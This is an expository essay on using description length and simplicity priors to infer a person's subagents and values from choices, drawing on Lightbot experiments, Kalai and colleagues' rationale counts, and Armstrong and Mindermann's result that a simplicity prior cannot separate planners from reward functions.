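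One agent learned to go to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one goal more often than the other. After training, the agent could reach both. When the experimenters removed the network for π and let the default policy act alone, the agent went only to the more frequent goal, because the default network had learned to ignore the cue. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex make a similar mistake, often heading for a familiar place instead of the one they are supposed to find. Moskovitz and colleagues found the same division in the Stroop task, in which people name the color a word is printed in when the word names a different color. The default network learned only to read the word, and the other network overrode it when the task was to name the color.

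In earlier models of this kind, designers usually had to withhold some information from the default policy by hand. Here, the complexity penalty was enough to make the two networks use different information. This is good evidence that favoring short descriptions can produce something like habit alongside something like deliberation.

It is much weaker evidence of how many parts a mind has, because the designers supplied the two policies. Moskovitz and colleagues simulated a choice task that psychologists use to distinguish planning from repeating whatever brought a reward. Planning appeared in one policy and repetition in the other only at carefully chosen settings. Across large parts of the range they tried, the policies mixed the two styles, and either style could dominate in either policy. The default policy also has no goals of its own, since it only learns to imitate the other one, so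 it is more like Ruth's television habit than a comfort-seeker whose wishes a friend might want to respect.

### When does reuse shorten a description?

The educational game Lightbot gives a simple case of reuse. The player writes a program that moves a robot around a grid and switches on all the lights. In an example from *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), the robot performs 18 actions, which include the sequence "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" three times. If the player stores this sequence as a subroutine, which the main program can call by name, the whole program needs 13 instructions, 4 in the subroutine and 9 in the main program.

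In general, a subroutine of m instructions that the program calls k times saves

(k − 1)(m − 1) − 1

instructions. Here that is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A subroutine that the program calls only once makes it one instruction longer. Reuse therefore shortens a description only if the part is long enough and recurs often enough to repay the cost of defining it. A motive such as comfort could easily meet that condition, because it can influence thousands of evenings and takes only a few bits to state.

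But the parts that recur most need not be motives. "Walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" is a useful part of a program but has no goals. Ruth's worker and comfort-seeker would presumably share her eyesight, memory and ability to imagine the evening ahead, and a short description would include each of those abilities only once. The two motives might then appear as minor settings of one planning system, with the main divisions between seeing, remembering and planning.

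A description can also save bits by keeping the effects of different needs separate. If an agent has four needs with ten levels each, a table of its responses must cover 10,000 combinations. If each need adds its own score to each action, 40 scores per action are enough. An observer could describe such an agent as four subagents, but the same 40 scores also describe a single agent who adds up four considerations. The saving therefore shows that the needs contribute separately, but not whether they belong to separate agents.

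### Do people choose the shortest program?

Researchers can't normally see how a person has organized a plan, so Correa and colleagues had people write their plans as Lightbot programs. 193 people completed the experiment, and the analysis covered the 171 who had taken at most three college programming courses. Each person had ten puzzles to solve and could define up to four subroutines. The shortest program for a puzzle earned a bonus of $0.40, and longer programs earned less.

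People tended to write short programs. A model in which programs with more instructions are less likely predicted their programs far better than random choice did. But it couldn't explain why some programs were much more popular than others that were equally short or shorter. Correa and colleagues got better predictions from a model in which people prefer subroutines they have already used. If someone has made n subroutine calls, k of them to a particular subroutine, then the next call goes to that subroutine with probability k/(n + α) and to a new one with probability α/(n + α). α controls how readily people create new subroutines.

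This model can also serve as a code in which a subroutine's name gets shorter each time the program calls it. The last column of the table shows the probabilities Correa and colleagues report for six programs, converted into bits.

| Puzzle | People who wrote the program | Robot's actions | Instructions | Bits in the reuse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, popular program | 59 | 18 | 13 | 46.1 |
| A, rare program | 1 | 15 | 13 | 47.9 |
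| B, popular program | 50 | 22 | 15 | 53.1 |
| B, rare program | 3 | 22 | 15 | 56.9 |
| C, popular program | 19 | 20 | 16 | 50.6 |
| C, rare program | 3 | 20 | 15 | 54.1 |

In puzzle C, most of these people gave up some of their bonus to write a longer program that used one short subroutine more often. The rare program has fewer instructions, but the popular one is 3.5 bits shorter under the reuse code. The experiment is therefore evidence against one measure of length, in which every instruction counts equally. People may still favor programs that are short in some other language, but an observer has to find out which one.

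Correa and colleagues compared the models using BIC, after adding to each a preference for fewer robot actions. Over the whole experiment, the reuse model described the participants' programs in about 3,500 fewer bits than the model based on instruction counts. So an observer who applies MDL to these people will conclude that they don't minimize the number of instructions.

This may not extend far beyond the game. Correa and colleagues point out that the visible slots for subroutines may have encouraged people to reuse them, and that a program written for a robot may differ from the plan in the writer's head. They also standardized 52% of the programs before fitting the models, for instance by inserting a subroutine wherever it would fit. That could favor the reuse model, although they report similar results when they controlled for it.

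### From behavior back to mechanism

Suppose that minds do have reusable parts and do favor short programs. An observer who compresses a person's behavior could still arrive at different parts. A description of a mechanism is always a description of its behavior as well, because the receiver can run it and see what it does. If M is the mechanism and π is the policy it produces, then

K(π) ≤ K(M) + c,

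where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of the instruction to run M. Nothing similar holds in the other direction, because a long mechanism may do exactly what a much shorter one would have done. The shortest description of behavior gives a lower limit on the complexity of the mechanism, apart from the constant, and the true mechanism may be far above it.

In another Lightbot example, the mechanism is known. *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* (Ho, Sanborn and colleagues, 2018) shows a sequence of robot actions produced by a 33-instruction program that a person wrote. A computer search found a 26-instruction program, also with four processes, that produces the same actions. The shorter program repeatedly calls one large subroutine for crossing a set of stairs, while the person's program has a subroutine for reaching and crossing the second set of stairs that runs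 only once. An observer who saw the robot's actions and applied MDL would prefer the shorter program to the person's, and would get the parts wrong.

A defender of MDL can reply that the method only has to be right more often than its rivals. If short mechanisms are more common than long ones, then the shortest mechanism that fits the behavior is the best single guess. That is correct, but it depends on how common short mechanisms actually are. Ho and colleagues tested a model in which each extra instruction makes a program e (about 2.72) times less probable. On that assumption, the 26-instruction program is about 1,100 times more probable than the one the person wrote.

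Ho and colleagues also tested whether human observers rely on program length. They showed 77 people animations of the robot and offered a bonus for reconstructing the program behind its actions as closely as possible. The reconstructions were typically longer and less deeply nested than randomly sampled programs that fitted the actions. A model based only on length failed to distinguish the reconstructions from the random programs in all five rounds of testing, while a model that also included features such as nesting depth and main program length succeeded in all five. People who try to work out someone else's plan therefore seem to expect something other than the shortest program. The study doesn't report whether this made people's guesses more accurate.

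A mind's own compression would give a different result from an observer's, partly because the mind compresses solutions to all the tasks it has faced, while the observer compresses a record of only a few. A habit that Ruth formed at school may be worth keeping because it once served in hundreds of situations, but if it shows up in only two of the recorded evenings, the observer will list those evenings as exceptions. The mind also has limited time to act, whereas description length ignores how long a program takes to run. The shortest program that reproduces Ruth's behavior may therefore compute every choice from scratch where her brain uses a stored answer.

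Moskovitz and colleagues' agents show how the shortest description can miss parts of an agent. When the simulation rewarded one action for a long time, the default policy gradually copied it, so both networks stored the same behavior. The shortest description would state that behavior only once. In another simulation, the agents chose between options with several features. With a lower penalty for departing from the default policy, the agents weighed all the features, while the default policy still relied mainly on one. An observer who saw only the choices would describe a single agent that weighs all the features, since including the default policy would lengthen the description without saving bits elsewhere.

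Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent would be just as hard to identify once it had finished learning. It acts on the sum of four estimates, so a single network that produced the sums directly would make the same moves in every situation. The mechanism really does contain four subagents, each with its own goal, but an observer can describe the finished agent's behavior without them.

Other kinds of data would help in both cases. In the Stroop simulation, the agent took longer to respond when its two policies disagreed, so an observer who timed its answers could find signs of a default policy that its choices alone might hide. The modular agent and the single network behaved differently from each other during learning, and again after the experimenters held one of the levels constant. Similarly, an observer would learn more about Ruth's parts by watching her acquire her habits, or by completely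 satisfying one of her needs and seeing whether the rest of her behavior stayed the same, than from a longer record of ordinary evenings.

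## Is the best explanation the one with the fewest subagents?

Counting subagents is simpler than counting bits, and the earliest formal version of the proposal counted subagents. Kalai and colleagues explain a person's choices with a set of preference orderings, called rationales. For every menu, the option the person picks must be the menu's highest-ranked option in at least one ordering. They recommend the smallest such set and write r(c) for its size, where c is the person's choice function. If each ordering belongs to a subagent and the subagents take turns, r(c) is the smallest number of subagents that could have made the choices.

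A person has an r(c) of 1 if a single ordering of the options explains all of their choices. This is true exactly when removing an unchosen option from the menu never changes the choice, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The count can differ from the number of motives in an ordinary description. Imagine a man who does the most moral thing available unless it would cost him too much, in which case he does whatever suits him best. If he can either keep his money or donate a tenth of it, he donates the tenth. If he can also donate all of it, the most moral option costs too much, so he keeps everything. No single ordering produces both choices, and his r(c) is 2. A second man gives up on morality only when even the most moral option isn't moral enough. His description also includes two motives, but Kalai and colleagues point out that one ordering reproduces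 his choices. It ranks the sufficiently moral options by how moral they are and puts all the others below them, ranked by self-interest.

### How many orderings does anyone need?

With N options, N orderings can explain any choice function at all. The observer writes one ordering for each option, with that option first, and cites the matching ordering whenever the person picks something. Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 orderings are always enough:

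1. Take any option b that the person doesn't pick from the full menu of N options.
2. For each other option a, write an ordering with a first and b second. The rest can come in any order. This gives N − 1 orderings.
3. If the person picks some a other than b from a menu, the ordering for a explains it.
4. If the person picks b, the menu isn't the full one, so some option x is missing. The ordering for x has x first and b second, so b is its favorite among the options present.

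The same N − 1 orderings work for everyone who doesn't pick b from the full menu, so they contain almost no information about this person. Almost all of it is in the list of which ordering applies to which menu. For ten options, the nine orderings take 196 bits, and the sender still has to transmit that list, which amounts to transmitting the choices.

Kalai and colleagues also proved that almost all choice functions need the full N − 1 orderings. Suppose that N − 2 or fewer were enough to explain a person's choices. The observer can always rearrange these orderings so that each has a different option at the top, which leaves at least two options, a and b, that are not at the top of any ordering. Let T be the set of top options from the orderings that rank a above b. The person then never picks a from a menu that contains a, b and all of T, because every ordering that ranks a above b has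 its top option on the menu, and every other ordering ranks b above a.

This is a severe restriction. The observer can choose which option to call a and which to call b so that T contains at most half of the other N − 2 options. There are then at least 2^((N−2)/2) menus from which the person must never pick a. Someone who picked at random from every menu would avoid a in all of them with probability at most (1 − 1/N)^(2^((N−2)/2)). There are fewer than N²·2^N ways to choose a, b and T, so multiplying by that number bounds the probability that random choices satisfy the restriction for any of them. This bound tends to zero as N grows, and with 20 options it is below 0.2%.

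"Almost all" here means almost all choice functions when each is counted as equally likely, as if people rolled a die for each menu. Similarly, almost no series of coin tosses has a short description. Real people's choices are far from random, so the result doesn't imply that they need many orderings. But when r(c) is high, the observer has to ask whether the person's choices lack a pattern or have one that is hard to describe as orderings taking turns.

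These results also assume that the person picks exactly one option from each menu. If several options can be equally acceptable, the simple upper limit on the number of orderings rises from N − 1 to 2^N, according to *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007). *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) leaves open how many orderings such people actually need.

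### The second-largest slice of cake

Amartya Sen described a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, and the economist Daniel McFadden mentioned restaurant customers who order the second-cheapest wine. Suppose there are four slices, from A, the largest, to D, the smallest. The guest takes B when all four are on the plate but C when B is missing, and takes B rather than A when those are the only two. Two orderings explain everything the guest does:

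| Ordering | Plates it explains |
|---|---|
| B, A, D, C | Those with both A and B, and the plate with only C and D |
| C, D, A, B | Those with one of A and B, and at least one of C and D |

Each doubling of the number of slices requires one more ordering. If the plate has at least two slices from the larger half, the second-largest slice is one of them, and the orderings for that half explain the choice. If it has none, the orderings for the smaller half explain the choice. Each old ordering can cover both halves by listing the larger half's slices first. If the plate has exactly one slice from the larger half, the guest takes the largest slice on it from the smaller half, and one new ordering covers all such plates. N options therefore require log₂ N orderings, rounded up.

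Fewer orderings won't work. Let z be the smallest slice, and for each other slice consider the set of orderings that place it above z. No slice can be above z in every ordering, because the guest picks z from a plate holding only those two. Two slices x and y also can't be above z in exactly the same orderings. If x is larger than y, the guest takes y from a plate of x, y and z, and Kalai and colleagues show that the observer can rearrange the orderings so that x always comes before y when both are above z. Some ordering must therefore have y above z and x below z. So each of the other N − 1 slices needs a different set of orderings, and n orderings have only 2ⁿ − 1 subsets that leave at least one out. N is therefore at most 2ⁿ.

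With ten slices, the guest needs four orderings, which take 87 bits. If the sender also names one of the four for each of the 1,013 plates with at least two slices, at 2 bits each, the total is 2,113 bits, not much less than the 2,290 bits of a complete table of choices. The sender could instead give a single ordering by size, which takes 22 bits, and the instruction "take the second", which takes 3 bits if the code has a list of eight such instructions, for a total of 25 bits. The sender could also generate the four orderings from the single one by repeated halving, but then the message has to include the halving procedure, which is more complicated than "take the second".

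The number of subagents the guest has therefore depends on which rules the language allows. The guest has four if the only rule is that one subagent at a time takes its favorite, but one if a rule can refer to a position in an ordering. An observer could also describe two subagents, a polite one that rules out the largest slice and a greedy one that takes the largest slice left. All three descriptions give the same choice from every plate.

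Kalai and colleagues concede that the smallest set of orderings is far from the explanation anybody would give, which is that the guest doesn't want to look greedy. They attribute the mismatch to the fact that their method uses no information about what the options are. That is only part of the reason, because an observer who knew nothing about cake could still notice that the guest always takes the second item in a fixed ordering.

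### The middle candidate and the popular field

The mismatch is much larger for a voter who lines up the candidates from left to right and picks the middle one. Kalai and colleagues consider only menus with an odd number of candidates, so that there always is a middle one, and prove that

N − 6√N < r(c) ≤ N − √N + 1.

With 100 candidates, explaining the voter's choices takes between 41 and 91 orderings. A better explanation may be that the voter balances two fixed, opposite rationales in every choice. For example, a left-wing subagent and a right-wing subagent could take turns crossing out the candidate they like least until one is left. The voter therefore has one subagent, two, or more than 40, depending on the rule for combining subagents.

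Their other example is a recruiting officer who ranks the candidates for an academic job but always appoints the highest-ranked one from whichever field has the most candidates. If there are J fields, each with at least two potential candidates, r(c) is J. Each of the J orderings is the officer's original ranking with the candidates from one field moved to the top. Kalai and colleagues count this among the cases where the smallest set matches the intuitive explanation. But if we treat each ordering as a subagent, the officer has J subagents that each favor a different field, even though the officer has no favorite field and only one opinion about who is good.

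The table compares the two ways of describing each person, assuming that the recruiting officer has ten candidates, two in each of five fields, and that choosing a rule takes 3 bits. The bit counts for the smallest set of orderings don't include the bits needed to specify when each ordering applies.

| Person | Fewest orderings | Bits for those orderings | Alternative description | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
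| Tea-party guest, 10 slices | 4 | 87 | One ordering, "take the second" | 25 |
| Recruiting officer, 10 candidates | 5 | 109 | One ordering, each candidate's field, "best from the largest field" | 48 |
| Voter, 100 candidates | At least 41 | At least 21,500 | One ordering, "take the middle one" | 528 |

### When does each ordering apply?

Kalai and colleagues call for research into more structured explanations, because a set of orderings is more appealing when it is easy to say which one applies. In a doctoral thesis, Petralia studied an explanation in which each option has its own ordering and the person uses the ordering of the most salient option on the menu. The restaurant customer whose choice depends on frog's legs fits this pattern, with frog's legs as the most salient dish.

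With ten options, this model can use ten orderings, one more than the nine that are enough to explain anyone's choices. But it is far more restrictive, because a simple rule determines which ordering applies. One salience ordering and ten preference orderings determine every choice and take 240 bits to specify, so the model can produce at most 2²⁴⁰ of the roughly 2²²⁹⁰ possible choice functions. A model with more orderings can therefore be much easier to refute than one with fewer, if it also restricts when each ordering applies.

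Ambrus and Rozen showed that a simple rule isn't enough either if the observer can keep adding subagents. Their result covers rules that combine the subagents' preferences in the same way on every menu, so it applies even when the subagents don't take turns. They conclude that researchers need reliable, independent information about the number of subagents. A count in bits has an advantage over r(c) because it includes both the subagents and the rule, but it can't supply that information.

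Kopylov (2019), in *Minimal Rationalizations*, adds that the smallest set usually isn't unique. For example, with the tea-party guest's four slices, slice A can move to third or last place in the ordering B, A, D, C, and the pair of orderings will still explain everything the guest does. The last two slices in the ordering C, D, A, B can also change places with the same result. At least six pairs of orderings therefore work equally well. They differ in how much the first subagent wants the largest slice, so a friend who wanted to satisfy both subagents would have to guess how much that slice matters to the first.

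Kopylov's remedy uses different data, a record of every option that the person sometimes picks from each menu, and requires each subagent's favorite to be among those options. For at least 95% of the choice patterns that two orderings can explain in this way, only one pair works, and the observer can find it from menus of up to three options. With more than two orderings, the smallest set is rarely unique. The requirement also excludes the tea-party guest. If someone's choice from each menu never varies, all the subagents must have the same favorite on every menu, so the model reduces to a single ordering.

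### Finding the smallest set

An observer who accepts r(c) as the right measure may still be unable to calculate it. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that finding the smallest set of orderings is NP-complete when the observer has seen choices from an arbitrary collection of menus. No known method quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem, although checking a proposed answer is quick.

The proof translates a problem known to be hard into a set of choices. Suppose a host wants to divide party guests into as few groups as possible, with everyone in a group knowing everyone else in it. Each guest gets a menu that lists that guest, everybody the guest doesn't know, and one dummy option, and a person choosing from the menu picks that guest. If two guests are strangers, each is on the other's menu, so no single ordering can explain both choices, because it would have to rank each guest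 above the other. If the guests in a group all know one another, a single ordering that puts them first explains the choices from all their menus. The smallest number of orderings that explains every choice therefore equals the smallest number of groups, and a quick method for finding one would also find the other.

Demuynck (2011) showed in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior* that the problem is NP-complete even if the observer only has to decide whether two orderings are enough. Deciding whether one is enough is easy.

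Apesteguia and Ballester found that the search takes much less time relative to the amount of data if the observer has seen a single choice from every possible menu. This is partly because the number of menus, and so the amount of data, doubles with each new option. Their method tries every set of up to N − 2 orderings. It is impractical even for ten options, because there are about 3 × 10⁵² ways to fill in eight orderings.

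Researchers therefore settle for estimates. Kopylov describes a study in which Crawford and Pendakur used five orderings to fit 500 household decisions about buying different kinds of milk. They went through the data in random order and calculated lower and upper limits for the number of orderings. The subagents in that study would be types of household, not parts of a person, but the mathematics is the same.

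### Second preferences and slips

A perfect fit may itself be the wrong aim, because people make mistakes. If someone means to press the button for tea and presses coffee, r(c) may require a whole new subagent to explain it. Liang (2019), in *Inference of preference heterogeneity from choice data*, proposed choosing the number of orderings k that minimizes

k + λ·εₖ,

where εₖ is the number of choices that the best set of k orderings fails to explain, and λ is the weight given to each failure. An extra ordering is worth including only if it explains more than 1/λ additional choices. If λ is above 1, the method gives the smallest set that fits perfectly, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. If λ is low enough, it gives one ordering and treats all other choices as mistakes.

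Liang illustrates the method with customers who choose among ten main courses. When frog's legs are on the menu, the customers trust the chef and prefer dishes that are difficult to cook. Otherwise they prefer easy ones. They don't always order their favorite. From a menu of three dishes, they choose their first preference 86% of the time, their second 12%, and their third 2%. The share of choices that remains unexplained falls as follows:

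| Orderings | Choices left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.04% |

The large drop comes with the second ordering, which suggests two real preferences and some noise. A perfect fit would require six orderings. Liang applied the method to the milk data and identified some of Crawford and Pendakur's five orderings as noise too.

Liang proved that with enough data the method finds the true number of orderings K, provided that the observer chooses λ so that 1/λ divided by the number of choices lies between p and d(1 − p)^K. Here p is the probability of a mistake, and d measures how often the true orderings visibly conflict. To calculate d, the observer takes the choices that the person would make without mistakes and forms as many non-overlapping groups of K as possible, where each group has K different picks that were all available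 on all K menus. The number of groups divided by the number of choices is d, which can't exceed 1/K. For two orderings, a suitable λ can exist only if mistakes make up less than about 27% of choices. Liang puts the limit at 10% for five orderings.

In Liang's method, an extra ordering has to explain a number of additional choices that grows with the record. In MDL, describing an ordering of ten dishes takes 21.8 bits however long the record is. But when there are several orderings, the sender also has to transmit which one applies to each choice, and the number of bits this takes does grow with the record. More data therefore doesn't necessarily lead MDL to accept spurious orderings. Explaining a rare mistake by a rarely used third ordering saves little, because the sender still has to use bits to indicate that the third ordering applies.

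Liang's method doesn't count the information needed to specify which ordering applies to each choice. If two orderings are exact opposites, it counts every choice from a menu of two dishes as explained, since each dish is the favorite of one ordering. But specifying the ordering takes as many bits as stating the choice. Naming frog's legs as the trigger, out of eleven dishes, takes 3.5 bits once and makes it unnecessary to specify the ordering each time. Counting bits, unlike Liang's method, therefore favors an explanation that identifies what triggers the change in preference.

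Some subagents remain invisible to any such method. In one of Liang's examples, a person has three orderings of three options:

- x₁, x₂, x₃
- x₁, x₃, x₂
- x₃, x₂, x₁

In any menu, the option ranked highest under the second ordering is also ranked highest under the first or the third, so the method can never find all three, however much data there is. It also misses any subagent that never controls a choice.

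To infer preferences, Liang penalizes the number of different choices that a set of preference orderings could explain, rather than the number of orderings. Penalizing only the number of orderings favors sets that support the widest possible range of choices, so an observer who looks for the fewest subagents will tend to exaggerate how much they disagree. Under certain conditions, Liang's penalty recovers everything the true orderings imply about choices, but not the orderings themselves. Recovering those requires information about the context of each choice, such as what time it was or who else was present.

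### Committees that must agree

The smallest number of subagents is different again under unanimity, where a change happens only if no subagent objects. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and are offered exchanges for other pizzas. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They will exchange mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer, but at least one of them vetoes every other exchange. An outsider who took the pair for a single person would see someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom and otherwise keeps the pizza they already have.

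The order dimension is the size of the smallest such committee, meaning the fewest complete rankings for which the system prefers B to A exactly when all of them place B above A. For these three pizzas it is 2, because a single ranking would have to put anchovy somewhere and would then accept at least one exchange that the two-member committee refuses. The committee can describe a policy that r(c) can't, because the choice between anchovy and pepperoni depends on which one is already on the table as well as on what is on offer.

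Here too, the number of subagents depends on the decision rule. Suppose a single agent values mushroom at 1, anchovy at 1.5 and pepperoni at 2, and exchanges pizzas only for a gain of at least 1. This agent accepts and refuses exactly the same exchanges as John and David. The observer can therefore describe the behavior as that of two subagents with vetoes or one agent who ignores gains smaller than 1.

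The essay also argues that such a committee has a reason to dissolve itself. John could give up his veto on exchanging mushroom for anchovy if David gives up his on exchanging anchovy for pepperoni. They could then go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. This deal might be unfair if one kind of offer is more common than the other, so in the essay they decide at random whether to remove each veto, with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often. Once both vetoes are gone, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy above mushroom, and this ranking has order dimension 1. The smallest description of their behavior now has only one subagent, even though John and David both still exist and have the same tastes as before.

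*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that its argument is informal. The argument assumes that the two members expect the same offers, and that they think ahead when they make the deal but not when they accept or refuse a pizza. Elliott Thornley, whose work on incomplete preferences prompted the essay, objected in a comment that it considers only this shortsighted use of the veto. A committee that remembered which pizzas it had turned down could refuse to end up with anything that both members liked less than one of those, without ever deciding between anchovy and pepperoni. If Thornley is right, a committee of two could last indefinitely without wasting anything, and the observer would have no reason to expect its order dimension to fall to 1.

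## Can a preference for simplicity recover a person's values from behavior?

To help Ruth, a friend has to know what she values, which is hard to infer from her behavior even if she is a single agent. An evening of television suggests that she values television if she is good at getting what she wants, but it may only be a lapse if she is bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer can't work out what a person wants and how well she pursues it by looking for the shortest account of both together.

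The question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a field in which researchers infer an agent's goals from its behavior. In the 2000 paper that introduced the field, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued that a statement of what an agent wants often describes its behavior much more briefly than a policy does (cited in Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If so, looking for short descriptions of behavior might be a way to find out what people want.

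### Planners and reward functions

A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases. A perfectly rational planner would turn any reward function into the best policy for it, while a forgetful or impulsive one would produce a worse policy. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

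Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and how the environment responds to each action. No real observer knows this much, but the assumption makes their negative results stronger, because watching Ruth for another year can't help someone who can already predict everything she will do. The observer still has to decide how much of her policy to attribute to her values and how much to her planner.

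Any reward function is compatible with any policy. Given a policy π and a reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. For example, Ruth might care only about collecting stamps but have a planner that ignores them.

An observer who starts by treating all planners as equally likely learns nothing about a person's reward function from her policy. Suppose Ruth faces three situations with two actions in each, and her reward for each action is either 1 or −1. There are then 8 possible policies and 2⁶ = 64 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the 8 policies to each of the 64 reward functions, so there are 8⁶⁴ planners. Whichever reward function Ruth has, exactly one-eighth of the planners assign it the policy that the observer sees. Since the observer started with all planners equally likely, watching Ruth doesn't change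 the probability of any reward function.

To do better, the observer has to assume that some planners are more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for this assumption to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

### What a wrong guess can cost

The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that this one earns. Someone who doesn't know Ruth's reward function might still hope to find a cautious way of helping her that would turn out reasonably well whatever she wants. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues limits that hope. For any policy π that the helper follows,

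max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In words, some reward function makes the helper's policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake anyone could make.

To see why, suppose a friend decides each evening whether Ruth works or watches television. Either work is worth 1 to her and television −1, or the reverse. If the friend makes her work on a fraction q of the evenings, the average regret is 2(1 − q) if she values work and 2q if she values television. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, which is half of the worst possible regret. The general proof likewise compares R, the reward function under which the worst mistake occurs, with −R. Whatever the helper does, the regret under R and the regret under −R add up to at least the worst possible regret.

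A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper noted that Everitt and colleagues had already published this theorem, and recommended giving more attention to the argument about simplicity. The reviewer was right that the simplicity argument is the novel part. It is hardly surprising that an observer can't learn a person's values without assuming something about the planner.

### When the person is rational

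Observers can't fully identify someone's reward function even if they know that she is rational. Rawat and Rust describe a large family of reward functions that lead to the same behavior. Choose any function h of situations, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s with

r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next situation, E is the expected value and β is the weight that the person gives to the next period. The change works like a loan. Ruth receives a bonus for entering a situation and repays it in full when she leaves, so no plan becomes more attractive than another.

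An experimenter can remove much of this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can identify a rational agent's reward function, up to a constant, from its behavior in two environments that respond to its actions differently enough. A change to the reward function that doesn't affect the agent's behavior in one environment generally does affect it in the other.

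This kind of experiment does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Their argument holds even if the observer knows what the person does in every environment, because a planner that ignores the reward function can reproduce the person's behavior in all of them.

### Why simplicity seemed likely to help

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. In machine learning, they show that no method of learning from examples is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The usual reply is that some problems are more likely than others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if problems with short descriptions get more weight, some methods do better than others on average, though perhaps not by much.

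An observer could apply the same remedy to values by preferring, among all the planners that would make Ruth watch television, the ones that are easy to describe. Most of the 8⁶⁴ planners in the example above are huge arbitrary tables, and this preference would exclude nearly all of them. But it wouldn't exclude the planner that always returns Ruth's policy, which is very easy to describe once the observer has described the policy.

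### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that reproduce any policy π while giving no useful information about what the person values. Two of them use a greedy planner, p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. For any planner p, −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ruth |
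|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, (p_π, 0) | Returns π for every reward function | 0 for everything | She values nothing |
| Greedy, (p_g, R_π) | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy, (−p_g, −R_π) | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants to do |

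Economics has a construction similar to the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust point out that if a person takes action a in situation s with probability π(a|s), an analyst can always set the reward equal to log π(a|s). This reward fits the behavior perfectly and makes the person optimal, but it only restates how often she does each thing.

A helper who accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for Ruth, and one who accepted the greedy pair would conclude that she needs no help. Neither helper could recognize manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that someone overrides a person's values by putting her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret. Under both pairs, whatever Ruth does is optimal by her own reward function, so her regret is zero in every situation and no advertisement, threat or drug could count as overriding her values.

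### How close these pairs are to the shortest

Let K(p, R) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the pair (p, R) in some language. Armstrong and Mindermann consider four operations on pairs. F₁, F₂ and F₃ turn a pair into the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs for the same policy. F₄ turns (p, R) into (−p, −R).

All four operations are easy to program. F₁, for example, runs p on R to get the policy, wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and adds a reward function that is always zero. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of the operations ever adds more than c bits:

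K(Fᵢ(p, R)) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every pair (p, R) and every i.

A language designed to encode a favored account of Ruth as a single digit could be c-reasonable only for a very large c, because the indifferent pair would be far longer than one digit.

The main proof then takes four steps:

1. Let (p, R) be the shortest pair compatible with π.
2. Applying F₁ to it gives the indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), which is also compatible with π.
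3. Because the language is c-reasonable, K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c.
4. No compatible pair is shorter than (p, R), so the indifferent pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest. Using F₂ and F₃ instead gives the same result for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

The strength of this result depends on c. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that the corresponding constant in the submitted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper could be large, and asked for an upper limit. The published version doesn't provide one and requires only that c seem intuitively low enough.

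If c is 50, a degenerate pair could still be about 10¹⁵ times less probable than the shortest pair under the prior that corresponds to MDL. The proof rules out a larger gap, but it doesn't show that any degenerate pair is the shortest.

### Opposite values at about the same length

The fourth operation, F₄, turns (p, R) into (−p, −R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), because the two changes of sign cancel out. In a c-reasonable language, applying F₄ adds at most c bits. Applying it again restores the original pair, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits. If an observer has found the right account of Ruth, there is therefore another account of about the same length in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants and consistently fails to get it.

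Two extra minus signs make a description longer, but the shortest description can still have the wrong sign. For example, suppose a man always takes the least tiring route, and the code has a word for tiredness but none for rest. His behavior fits a planner that picks the highest score with a reward function equal to minus tiredness, and it also fits a planner that picks the lowest score with a reward function equal to tiredness. If "highest" and "lowest" take the same number of bits, the second description is shorter because it needs no minus sign, even though it implies that the man wants to be tired.

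Opposite values can also fit the same action without such a strange planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other here. If Alice is human, watching her on other evenings would normally show which one she has, but only because people already assume a lot about how others think.

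### Is the sensible pair longer?
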